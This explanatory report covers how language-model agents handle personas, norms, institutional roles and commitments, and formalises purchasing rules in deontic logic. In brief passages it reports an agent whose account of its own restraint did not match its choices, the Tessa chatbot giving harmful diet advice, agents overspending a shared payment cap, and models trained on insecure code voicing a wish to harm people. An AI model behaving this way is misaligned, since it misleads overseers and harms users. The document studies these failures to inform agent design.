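# Norms, institutional roles, unequal relationships and commitments in multi-agent AI systems

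## The agents and the four kinds of social structure

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, to help choose its actions. Companies and researchers use such agents to write software, look things up, make purchases and simulate social life. Designers usually give an agent a persona description, which sets out its role, traits, values, goals and manner in prose or labelled fields. Four other kinds of information matter once the agent deals with people and other agents. Norms are explicit rules about what is permitted, expected, obligatory or forbidden. Institutional roles are positions with duties, permissions and powers. A relationship model is an agent's record of how it and one other party are related, and a commitment is an obligation that one party has undertaken towards another.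 Computer scientists in the field of multi-agent systems worked on these ideas long before language models existed. It is still an open question how much of this information an agent can get from its persona description and how much needs a separate structure.

### How a language-model agent works

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. They describe such an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness builds the prompt (the text the model receives), then processes the answer, calls other programs and tracks the task's progress.

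The harness has to keep the records because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function, f(p) → a, that turns a prompt p into an answer a. Its parameters do not change between calls, so the second prompt has to include anything that should carry over from the first call. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it includes the earlier turns in each new prompt.

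Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe the resulting cycle. A model can only produce text, so it interacts with the outside world through tools, which are pieces of code that might read a file or submit a job. At each step, the harness selects which stored notes and instructions to include in the prompt, which has limited space, and shows the model which tools it may call. When the model returns a call, the harness runs it if the permissions allow, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again for the next step. Memory here means notes that the harness saves in one session and reloads in another.

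An agent loses whatever it does not save from a session. Devarajan and colleagues had an agent add measuring code to a genomics program, and after 50 tool calls it had a working result. Along the way it had learned, for example, that the build needed one extra setting, but it wrote none of this down. A second run would have to repeat the 50 calls and process the same 2.84 million tokens (word fragments) of input. A promise the agent made in the first session would be lost in the same way unless the software recorded it and put it back into the prompt.

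*NormGym* (2026), which tests how an agent copes with norms when it joins others as a newcomer, contains a compact example of the whole design. The system prompt, or standing instructions, gives the setting, the newcomer's role, its goals in order, its available actions, and the rewards and penalties. At every step the model also receives a picture of the scene and a short text with the current positions and the active goal. Memory holds the last ten steps, each with the action, the reasoning behind it and whether it brought a sanction (a penalty for breaking a rule). A separate buffer keeps up to five sanctioned steps that have dropped out of those ten. Memory also contains the agent's current guess about the norm, which is the only place where older steps without a sanction can leave a trace. *NormGym* used this setup with current models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the short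 memory was a choice about the harness rather than a result of using weak models.

Repeated decisions also bring variation. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, treat an agent that analyses data as a random mapping:

Q = A_r(D, Ξ)

Here r is the initial prompt with its context, D the data, Ξ the randomness in the model's responses and sometimes in its tools, and Q the analysis that the agent settles on. Q can differ between runs even when r and D are fixed. The study also found that an agent's account of its own conduct is unreliable. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search for a good-looking result, yet it chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when the outcome was statistically significant. This finding is about statistics, but it bears on rules in general because it shows that an agent can state a restriction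 and still make choices that depart from it.

### What changes when others are present

Wooldridge recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the study of multi-agent systems began with the image of a team of experts solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. The field later widened to cover everything that comes up when AI systems interact, including when they serve different interests.

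Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, complain that most current discussion is still about single agents, although any realistic setting also contains other agents, people and institutions with their own aims. In their example, an agent asked to book flights to a conference chooses a return after the last session. The next time, it books a return for the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. This is a nuisance for a lone user, but if other agents have already acted on the booking, the user may notice the problem many steps later, and someone then has to work out which actions to undo.

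Problems can also arise when no agent has made a mistake. In another of their examples, one agent books the flight and another books the hotel. No flight is available on the planned day, so the traveller has to stay an extra night. The hotel agent has to extend the reservation, but the preferred hotel may be full, and someone should check with the traveller. Whatever its character, each agent needs to know who depends on its work and who must approve a change.

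La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, trace part of the difficulty to training. Developers mostly train language models individually to answer users, then assign them roles for group work through prompts. The paper cites a survey by Cemri and colleagues that attributed 37% of failures in systems of several language-model agents to misalignment between agents or poor coordination.

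Van Duijn and colleagues review a benchmark in which agents coordinated well in Overcooked, a cooking game where the next useful move is mostly visible in the kitchen. They did badly at Hanabi, a card game where each player has to reason about what the partner believes. Even with extra prompting to think about the partner, the best agent reached only about half the maximum score at Hanabi. It ran on GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well current agents would do. The distinction between reading a scene and keeping track of another party's beliefs is still useful.

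### Gürcan and Challenger's proposal

*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) defines a social agent as one that enacts a role, and calls for designers to spell out that role in a persona description. Gürcan and Challenger argue that a bare label such as "caregiver" is too thin because it does not specify how the agent should interpret a situation or settle a trade-off. Their persona description has explicit fields for such things as values, responsibilities and boundaries.

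They add four complementary structures to this and define them in a single sentence. Norms specify what is permitted, expected or forbidden. A full statement of a norm also needs to cover what is obligatory, whom the rule applies to, and when. Agents can break norms, unlike physical limits, and sometimes have good reason to. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a man who speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. Everyone accepts the violation, and the speed limit remains in force.

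Institutional roles specify "formal responsibilities and authority relations". These duties and powers belong to the position, so they stay the same when its occupant changes. They also have limits. In Dignum and Dignum's example, a boss may ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to deliver it to the boss's home.

Relationship models cover "interactional asymmetries and mutual expectations" between agents. An asymmetry is any inequality between two parties, such as in knowledge, authority or dependence. Each model concerns one particular party. Dignum and Dignum imagine a customer who distrusts car dealers in general but has bought from one dealer several times and always found the information reliable. The customer's view of this dealer is separate from their view of the role, and it should guide the next purchase.

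Finally, commitments are obligations that one party, the debtor, explicitly takes on towards another, the creditor, and that persist across interactions. A norm, by contrast, binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A commitment lasts until the debtor fulfils it or it ends in some other recognised way, such as the creditor releasing the debtor.

Gürcan and Challenger write that they "do not claim that persona descriptions are sufficient for social agency", and they call norms, relationships, institutional roles and memory indispensable. They also call persona-based roles a "necessary foundation", but their argument is weaker than that wording suggests. They compare personas with role labels, sets of norms, institutional role models, and models of relationships and commitments. They favour personas because these express motives, priorities and manner in a form that a language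 model can use directly. This makes personas a convenient place to start, but it does not show that an agent without one could not act properly among others. Earlier generations of agents followed norms using formal rules alone. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so the claim still needs to be tested.

A purchasing example illustrates all four structures. A buying agent works for a laboratory, an approving agent may authorise spending, and a supplier's agent sells the goods. Purchases above 5,000 euros need approval, and the laboratory expects three quotes before an order. Both are norms, the first an obligation and the second an expectation. The approving agent's power to authorise spending belongs to an institutional role. A successor in the position would have the same power, and the buying agent cannot acquire it by writing "approved" on its own order. The supplier's agent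 knows the stock and the buying agent does not. This asymmetry is between two particular parties and belongs in the buying agent's relationship model. The buying agent has also promised the laboratory delivery by Friday, which is a commitment with the buying agent as debtor and the laboratory as creditor. The other two agents are not parties to it. None of these facts would follow from a persona description that made the buying agent thrifty, polite and punctual. The structures can also conflict. If the third quote has not arrived by Thursday, waiting for it may satisfy the expectation but break the promise.

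### From rules in logic to rules in prose

The four ideas come from research that accelerated in the 1990s, when agents followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Work on normative systems formally defined obligation, permission and prohibition. "Electronic institutions", from the early 2000s, were computing environments that admitted agents only in defined roles and under defined procedures. Other researchers built agents around explicit beliefs, goals and commitments. Language-model agents mostly get these kinds of information from sentences in a prompt.

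Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, put the two styles side by side. The older systems typically used deontic logic, the logic of obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). One of their examples reads:

O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park

In older multi-agent systems, a norm is written as a formal rule, such as "Agent A must pay the fee if it enters the park." A reasoning program can process the rule directly, and a monitoring agent can detect violations and impose fines. A designer can also prove that certain bad outcomes, such as gridlock, will never occur as long as the agents follow the rules. In systems built on language models, the counterpart is a system prompt instruction to respect users' privacy and communicate politely, added to training that has already steered the model away from harmful answers. How far "privacy" extends depends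 on what the model has learned about the word, which nobody can look up.

Messages between agents have changed in the same way. To get a price from a shop, a buying agent in an older system sent a structured message labelled as a request. A language-model agent can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!" and rely on the recipient to understand. The labels helped distinguish between kinds of request, as an example from Dignum and Dignum shows. A man would like to avoid a visitor to his university, so his agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants the host's agent to check its own records without contacting the visitor and explaining who is asking. Older agents had separate message types for asking another agent to check its records and asking it to contact someone else, but a sentence in ordinary English can easily leave unclear which is meant.

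This does not make the older approach better overall, because its agents needed a shared vocabulary in advance and coped badly with anything their programmers had not foreseen. Dignum and Dignum, who defend the approach, concede that it often lacked flexibility and scale. They also warn against reducing norms to hard constraints, since that would rule out the justified exceptions people make all the time.

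In their comparison of the two traditions, Dignum and Dignum mark norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in current agentic AI. That seems a fair description of common practice in late 2025, but exceptions have since appeared. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a management goal into a norm for a society of agents. The language model has to fill in a structured record rather than answer in prose. The record contains a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, the actions that the norm requires or forbids, and paths for enforcement and appeal. The model interprets the goal, and ordinary software can then check the record field by field, which it could not do with an instruction such as "be polite".

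## What a persona description can and cannot do

A persona description changes which text the model is likely to produce. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces this to two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to simulate many kinds of characters, because predicting text can require some representation of what a character believes and wants. For example, it may have to continue a story about a man who must recommend a colleague for a job he wants himself. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that one character, a helpful assistant, gives the answers they prefer. A persona in the prompt then shifts the model's likely output again, towards what such a person would plausibly write.

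Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this shift inside three open models. They used system prompts to give each model 275 roles, asked it the same 240 questions in each role, and averaged its activations (the numbers it computes while answering). The averages differed mainly along a few directions. Along the largest, the roles ranged from consultants and reviewers, which resemble the default assistant, to bards and ghosts. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on a role completely and stop identifying as an AI. So a role in the prompt is associated with a measurable change in the model's activations.

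A persona description does not guarantee that the model behaves as the role requires. Role theory, a framework from social psychology and sociology, distinguishes what others expect of someone in a position (the prescribed role) from what that person actually does (the enacted role). In *AROMA*, Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to chatbots that offer emotional support, and point out that a persona prompt sets only the prescribed role. Their example is Tessa, which the US National Eating Disorders Association deployed in 2023 as a supportive companion. Tessa steered users towards calorie restriction and weight monitoring, as a weight-loss coach might, and went offline after several users found this harmful.

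Ting and colleagues also coded the enacted roles in 7,515 support conversations. The supporter's role changed between consecutive turns 62% of the time when both parties were human and 36% of the time when one was an AI. This suggests that AI supporters are more rigid, but the 36% figure may partly reflect human supporters, because the largest dataset in the human–AI group contains replies from real counsellors, with only the clients' side rewritten by a model.

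### Why Gürcan and Challenger start from personas

Gürcan and Challenger set six criteria for a baseline, the minimum description from which a designer should build a social agent. It should be open to inspection, guide action, suit deliberation by a language model, persist over time, allow designers to attach norms, and be simple enough to evaluate. They then compare five candidates:

| Baseline | Strength | Limitation |
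|---|---|---|
| Role label | Short and easy to understand | Too abstract to guide conduct in a particular situation |
| Norm rules | Explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions | Weak on motives, style and conduct that no rule covers |
| Institutional role model | Firm formal structure with a clear place in an organisation | Less suited to natural, open-ended interaction |
| Relationship or commitment model | Good account of dependencies, expectations and obligations between agents | Needs a broader specification, so cumbersome as a minimum |
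| Persona description | Usable by a language model and rich enough to ground a role | Insufficient without norms, memory and relational structure |

The table doesn't score the candidates against the six criteria, and emphasizing different criteria would change the ranking. Norm rules are at least as easy to inspect as a persona and probably easier to evaluate, since an observer can often check whether an agent broke a rule. The preference for personas therefore rests mainly on their fit with language models. Even that advantage is limited, because a designer can also write a norm or a commitment into the prompt in plain English.

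The better argument for personas is that a description of an agent's priorities and manner might guide it in situations its rules don't cover. Gürcan and Challenger propose testing this by comparing agents that have rich personas with agents that have only role labels, then adding norms, commitments and relationship models. Other researchers have since measured some of what this experiment would show.

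### What a persona changes

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real chat requests in which a user gave the model a role and then a task. They prepared two versions of each request, identical except for the role. The requests included constraints such as a word count, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered, and each conversation continued for three to five turns with a simulated user. A program checked the constraints, and a language model graded most other qualities using checklists that didn't mention the persona.

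The personas often made answers more expert. Scores for the depth of expert content rose by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen3.5 models and by about 8 points in GPT-5.4, but barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a user asked for a framework and code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" raised the answer's depth score from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The new answer included a warning that the usual aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury.

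Instruction following got worse in all eight models, with strict accuracy falling by 17 to 30 points. The drop stayed almost the same after Ji and colleagues adjusted for longer answers. The models mostly followed rules about the outer format of the answer and broke rules about its content.

The evidence that personas increase unsupported detail is weaker. Scores for avoiding it changed by less than three points in every model, and the overall decline disappeared after adjusting for length. The most likely explanation is that personas produce more elaborate answers, which leave more room for invention. When Ji and colleagues sorted 321 such failures from one model, about a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were named entities or institutions.

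These results complicate the first row of Gürcan and Challenger's table because many of the personas were little more than a job title and still changed the substance of the answers. The results also matter for norms, which agents usually receive as explicit instructions. The evidence is indirect because a word limit is not a social norm, but designers shouldn't assume that a persona will help an agent follow the rules in the same prompt.

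A longer description may also have less influence than its author expects. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same stages and four kinds of action: reading, talking, testing and moving. Only the story differed, with the agent investigating a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a stolen diamond. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions using ten personas, each with a personality description of about 80 words.

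The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran most tests in the crime story. More talking in the medical story went with less success in two of the three models, so this pattern was not simply good strategy. Personas did matter within a single story, where success rates for different personas ranged from 0% to 100%. But a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained to recognise personas from behaviour in one story was right 10.4% of the time on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

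Personas carried over better between stories when their wording suggested particular actions. One persona preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues replaced these words with abstract phrases of similar meaning, the correlation measuring the persona's consistency across stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Directly ordering an agent to spend at least 60% of its actions on one activity usually increased that activity, although the story still affected how far the agent complied. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in dialogue, where the same personality specification gave different impressions depending on the assigned role and style.

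Describing the laboratory's buying agent as "responsible with money" is therefore a poor way to make sure it gets approval for large orders. The instruction "Ask the approving agent before spending more than 5,000 euros" will probably work better, but it is a norm, even if its author lists it as a personality trait.

### Persona drift

A persona can also lose its influence during a session, which researchers call persona drift. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in real coding sessions. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept the trained manner of an AI assistant, which includes disclaiming personal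 preferences.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drift appeared early and didn't build up steadily. It persisted after compaction, in which the harness condenses a long history to save space. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected answer format restored the manner in nearly all the models. On other format rules, however, this exchange worked no better than a similar one with no persona in it, so it may act as a general reset.

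The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.165 points for one model, and five judges disagreed even about its direction. Newer models also vary widely. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The study measures changes in a trained manner of speaking, which is quite different from breaking a norm or a promise. A model that says it likes Python, for example, has not necessarily neglected a duty.

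*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a more serious failure of a prompted persona. An agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user. This happened because the harness put the persona into the system prompt when a session started but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this arrangement with automated status checks before the user's message, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, compared with none of 20 when the persona was supplied on every turn.

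Some agents then seemed to recover, but when asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the persona in their system prompt. None of 20 sessions showed this confusion when a rich human conversation came just before the test, so the history alone could sometimes sustain the persona. Still, an agent's identity can depend on a line of harness code that its user never sees.

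Repeating the persona reduces drift but does not eliminate it. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD. Inserting the full persona again reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a brief reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most effective method reduced it by 87%, using a second model that compared the student's recent behaviour with a target and wrote a specific correction. This result may overstate the method's benefit, because the second model used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift.

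### The argument that a persona is not enough

Better models and harnesses might eventually solve drift, but the argument that a persona description is insufficient applies even to an agent that enacts its persona perfectly on every turn. This argument has four steps.

A description of one agent does not bind or inform the others. The supplier's agent sees the buying agent's persona only if someone puts it in the supplier's prompt, and even then it has no duty to act on it. For example, to test whether agents in a clinical pipeline defer to authority, the experimenters in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added text about the third agent's experience to the prompts of the fourth and fifth. In the comparison condition, the third agent made the same biased recommendation but the later agents received no such text.

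Agents can also act within their own roles and still break a rule that covers them all. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service agents could each compensate a customer up to a limit, with a shared cap on their total payments. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could have looked up earlier payments, but nothing in the original workflow made them stop at the cap.

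Calling itself a manager does not give an agent institutional power, which is the capacity to change others' duties or rights by an act that the institution recognises. If the buying agent were described in its persona as head of procurement, the laboratory would still have no reason to treat its approval as valid.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a title from the effect of power in a simulated incident review. A reporter wrongly blamed a vendor for the incident, and the reviewing agent had to find the real cause. The reporter was either a vice-president or an engineer, with or without power over the reviewer. Power raised the reviewer's error rate by 25 percentage points, while the senior title alone lowered it by 8.3 points. With only 48 runs, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the main experiment of 480 runs, reviewers wrongly blamed the vendor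 1.7% of the time when the report came from an intern and 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power, but those reporters differed in both title and power.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) found that role labels alone produced a bias towards authority in its experiments, because agents with authoritative roles held their positions while general agents were more flexible. So a title may well influence a discussion, but that doesn't mean the agent with the title is entitled to approve anything. If other agents are liable to confuse influence with the right to approve, the system needs a record of who holds which powers.

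Third, a fixed text does not record what an agent has since promised or what the other party has cancelled. Suppose a designer writes the buying agent's persona on Monday. On Tuesday the agent promises delivery by Friday, and on Wednesday the laboratory releases it from the promise. The persona reads the same on all three days. The message history may contain both events, but the agent still has to work out from them what it owes. Gürcan and Challenger accept that language models do not by themselves guarantee that commitments persist.

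Finally, a persona description imposes no consequence when an agent ignores it. Ji and colleagues detected broken constraints in their experiment only because they had written a program to look for them. Tessa's supportive role didn't stop it from giving harmful advice, and the problem came to light only after users complained. Ma and colleagues got better results without giving any agent a new character. They kept the models and tasks fixed and added controls to the workflow, such as an independent check of the evidence before a report became official. The failures they had targeted returned in 3 of 100 new runs, though they tested these repairs on a single model setup and their audits found other problems.

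### Does the argument depend on a narrow definition?

So far, "persona" has meant a fixed description of one agent. Gürcan and Challenger use the word more broadly, for a persona whose fields can also hold norms, relationships and commitments. Its stable part, the Persona Core, holds things such as values and longer-lived commitments, while a changing part, the Persona State, holds current priorities and the status of relationships. Before each decision, the agent can update the Persona State from memory and from stores outside the language model.

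This definition removes most of the third step. If the laboratory releases the buying agent on Wednesday, the software can update the commitment field before the agent next acts. But the persona then displays information that another component keeps. The system also needs rules for who may change the field. If the buying agent can delete its own promises, the record is of little use to the laboratory.

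The first step is partly right. The designer can inform the buying agent of a shared norm through a field in its persona, and can copy the norm into every other persona. But the copies may later differ, and the system then needs a way to decide which is correct. The second and fourth steps are almost entirely right. An "authority" field gives an agent power only if other agents or the payment system honour it, and a field that describes a penalty has no effect until a person or program detects the violation and applies the penalty.

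Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "persona" means. In its widest sense, the word could cover almost anything the harness puts in the prompt, which makes the claim that social agents need personas close to trivial. A persona could even instruct an agent to write each promise in a shared ledger. That would be sensible, but the ledger, not the persona, would hold the record, and it would do the same for an agent with a different persona.

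Developers can also train a character into a model instead of relying on the prompt. This partly addresses the first step, because every agent that runs on the model has then learned the same general rules. The training doesn't have to include demonstrations of the character's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

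Training can also make violations rarer, so the fourth step matters less in practice, but training attaches no consequence to the violations that remain. It is uncertain how firmly training fixes a character. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. In their tests, models stayed in character during coding and other well-defined tasks but drifted away from it in emotional conversations and when asked about their own nature. Training can change more than developers intend. In work that Marks and colleagues discuss, models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people.

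Training can't accomplish the other two steps. A model may have learned to act like a manager, but the laboratory still has to appoint it. The model's parameters don't change between calls, so they can't contain a promise that the agent made this morning. Even a general rule can go out of date. If the laboratory lowers its approval threshold from 5,000 euros to 3,000, an agent that learned the old figure in training will need to get the new one from another source.

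## Norms: stating what is permitted, expected and forbidden

An agent that receives a new rule, such as a lower approval threshold, must work out what the rule requires and what it leaves open. Deontic logic, which older multi-agent systems used to write norms, defines these ideas exactly. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern field in 1951.

### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

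The most cited and studied system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), is standard deontic logic. It needs only one basic operator, O. If p stands for "the order has approval", then Op means that the order ought to have approval. With ¬ for "not", the other two operators follow by definition:

Pp = ¬O¬p

Fp = O¬p

An act is forbidden (F) if there is an obligation to refrain from it, and permitted (P) if there is no such obligation. An act is optional if there is no obligation to do it or to refrain from it. Every act is therefore obligatory, optional or forbidden, and the permitted acts are the obligatory and optional ones.

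Under the definitions, two wordings of the laboratory's approval rule are equivalent. "Do not order without approval" is F(order ∧ ¬approval), where ∧ means "and". Replacing F with its definition gives O(order → approval), or "it ought to be that if there is an order, it has approval".

Logicians usually explain the operators through possible worlds. Op ("p is obligatory") is true if p holds in every possible world where all obligations are met. The actual world may not be one of these, so p can be false even when Op is true. This matters for software because a specification that simply rules out illegal behaviour doesn't cover what should happen when that behaviour occurs anyway. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, in their introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), quote a 1993 complaint that computer specifications often had this flaw.

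Standard deontic logic also fits English imperfectly. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) discusses two classic mismatches. In the logic, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong to most people. Conversely, anyone told "You may eat an apple or a banana" will conclude that they may eat an apple, but the logic doesn't allow this step.

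### Chisholm's puzzle

A more serious problem concerns duties that arise from a violation, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise. Roderick Chisholm raised it in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version about a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. Let k mean that you keep the promise and a that you apologise on Saturday. Four statements all seem true:

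- Ok: you ought to keep your promise.
- O(k → ¬a): it ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise.
- ¬k → Oa: if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise.
- ¬k: you do not keep it.

Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from this situation, even though the situation is consistent. One axiom lets us derive O¬a, a duty not to apologise, from O(k → ¬a) and Ok. Ordinary logic lets us derive Oa, a duty to apologise, from ¬k → Oa and ¬k. A further axiom, Op → ¬O¬p, rules out conflicting duties, so these two results contradict each other.

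Dropping that last axiom doesn't help much, because the two opposed duties remain, and in logics of this family a single such pair implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the third statement as O(¬k → a) removes the contradiction, but the statement then follows from Ok alone, and so does O(¬k → b) for any b. If the laboratory wrote its rules this way, a late buying agent's duty to report the delay would have no more force than its duty to order fifty chairs.

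A better repair builds the condition into the operator. O(B/A) means that when A is settled, B is obligatory if it is possible. The two rules about apologising become O(¬a/k) and O(a/¬k), which have the same form and do not clash. In the version that Carmo and Jones published in 2002, you have an actual duty to apologise once it is settled that you will not keep the promise. You also have an "ideal" duty to keep it and not apologise, so the logic can still represent the violation.

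The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can fulfil both duties, and that the theory leaves unclear which one should guide action. It suggests that they are duties of the same kind, in force at different times. This reading is also easier to program. Until Friday night, the buying agent has a duty to deliver the goods. If it misses that deadline, it then has a duty to report the delay, and the record still shows the missed deadline.

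Conditional norms cover duties that follow a violation. Defeasible norms hold by default but give way to recognised exceptions, so an agent covered by an exception has not violated the norm. Suppose the laboratory excuses late deliveries during a port strike. A buying agent that delivers late because of a strike has done nothing wrong, but one that is late because it forgot has broken a rule. Software that stores both cases as "rule did not apply" will fail to record the second agent's violation.

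### What "expected" means

Gürcan and Challenger use "expected" where a logician would use "obligatory", alongside "permitted" and "forbidden". None of the logician's three operators (permitted, obligatory and forbidden) captures "expected". If the laboratory's expectation of three quotes is an obligation without exceptions, every order with two quotes violates it. A permission is too weak, because an agent that may collect three quotes may also be free to collect none. "Expected" has at least three meanings, which an agent should record differently.

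"We expect the supplier to reply within two days" may be just a prediction from past behaviour. If the reply takes four days, the prediction was wrong, but the supplier has not broken any rule. An agent should treat such a prediction as a belief and revise it when the evidence changes.

People disapprove when someone fails to meet a social expectation. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who cuts in line at a café and can expect glares and rebukes. They argue that norms emerge from settled patterns of such reactions. Some of these norms are implicit, meaning that nobody can put them into precise words. One example is how close to stand during a conversation, which varies between cultures. A designer can't simply copy such a norm into a prompt, so an agent has to learn it from what others do and how they react.

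The third meaning is a default duty with exceptions, called a defeasible obligation. A laboratory that expects three quotes probably means that the buying agent must get them unless it has a good reason not to, such as there being only one manufacturer. When a quote is missing, the agent has violated the norm only if no exception applies, so the laboratory has to check for one first. From here on, the three-quotes rule has this meaning.

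### The parts of a norm

A formula such as Op leaves out much of what an agent needs to know, including who has the duty. In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar of institutions that divides a rule into five fields: who it covers, its modality (must, may or must not), its aim, its condition, and an "or else" that states the consequence of a violation. The laboratory could write its two rules like this:

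| Field | Approval rule | Three-quotes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any agent that buys for the laboratory | Any agent that buys for the laboratory |
| Modality | Must | Must, by default |
| Aim | Get authorisation from the approving agent before ordering | Get three quotes before ordering |
| Condition | The purchase costs more than 5,000 euros | Any purchase, unless only one supplier makes the item |
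| Or else | The laboratory suspends the agent's right to order | None stated |

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement a rule only if it has all five fields. A statement that lacks only the "or else" is a norm, in a narrower sense of the word than the one used here. A statement that also lacks the modality is a shared strategy, such as "buyers collect three quotes before ordering", which describes what people do without requiring it. A designer who uses this grammar therefore has to decide whether "expected" describes what agents do or states a duty.

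The empty field in the last row raises the question of whether a duty can exist without a penalty. In the AISB introduction, Boella and colleagues describe how the logician Alan Anderson made an early attempt to define obligation through sanctions. He proposed that p is obligatory if its falsity entails the sanction S. When critics objected that many violations go unpunished, he replied that S need only mean that a violation has occurred. On this view, the three-quotes rule is still a norm, and the laboratory can record a breach even if no penalty follows.

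Filling in the fields can expose loopholes. A buying agent could split a 7,200-euro centrifuge into two orders of 3,600 euros, neither of which meets the approval rule's condition. The laboratory could prevent this by defining a purchase as all orders for parts of the same item. It also has to specify what counts as authorisation, which depends on the institution's rules.

### From activation to expiry

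A norm can apply many times, so the software should keep the general rule separate from the individual cases it creates. Suppose that on Monday the buying agent plans to order the centrifuge as a single purchase of 7,200 euros. This meets the approval rule's condition, so the rule becomes active for that purchase. The software opens a case that names the agent, the item and the authorisation the purchase needs.

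If the approving agent authorises the purchase on Tuesday and the buying agent orders on Wednesday, the buying agent has fulfilled the norm. If it orders on Monday, it has violated the norm. Authorisation on Tuesday would not undo the violation, because the aim includes "before ordering", although it might affect how the laboratory responds. If the researchers instead decide on Tuesday that they don't need a centrifuge, the duty expires and nobody has violated the norm.

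An agent fulfils the duty to get approval at a single moment, but it complies with a prohibition, such as a ban on showing one supplier's quote to another, only by refraining for as long as the prohibition lasts. The software can detect a violation at any time, but it can't record full compliance until the prohibition ends.

The general rule can also expire or change. If the laboratory lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros on Wednesday, it has to decide whether the new threshold applies to a 4,000-euro purchase that the buying agent began preparing on Tuesday. A stored norm therefore needs a start date, an end date if there is one, and an instruction for purchases already under way.

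### When norms conflict

A program can look for a conflict by first checking whether two norms cover the same agent and whether their conditions can be true together. It then checks whether one norm requires or permits something that the other forbids. Separate fields make this comparison fairly simple if both norms use the same terms for the same things.

Other conflicts depend on events. If the third quote is late, for example, the agent cannot both follow the three-quotes rule and keep the promise of delivery by Friday. Comparing the texts of the norms will not reveal this conflict, so the agent also has to check whether it can still meet all its obligations. Standard deontic logic is a poor tool for reasoning about such conflicts because it has an axiom that duties never conflict.

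Designers of normative systems have adopted three criteria that lawyers have long used to settle conflicts between rules. Priority favours the rule from the higher authority, specificity the one that deals more narrowly with the case, and recency the later one.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose that in January the laboratory's director permits agents to spend up to 8,000 euros without approval on parts for a failed freezer. In June the director announces that every purchase above 3,000 euros needs approval. In July a freezer fails and needs a new compressor, which costs 4,000 euros. The January permission is more specific, but the June rule is more recent. Priority doesn't help because both come from the director.

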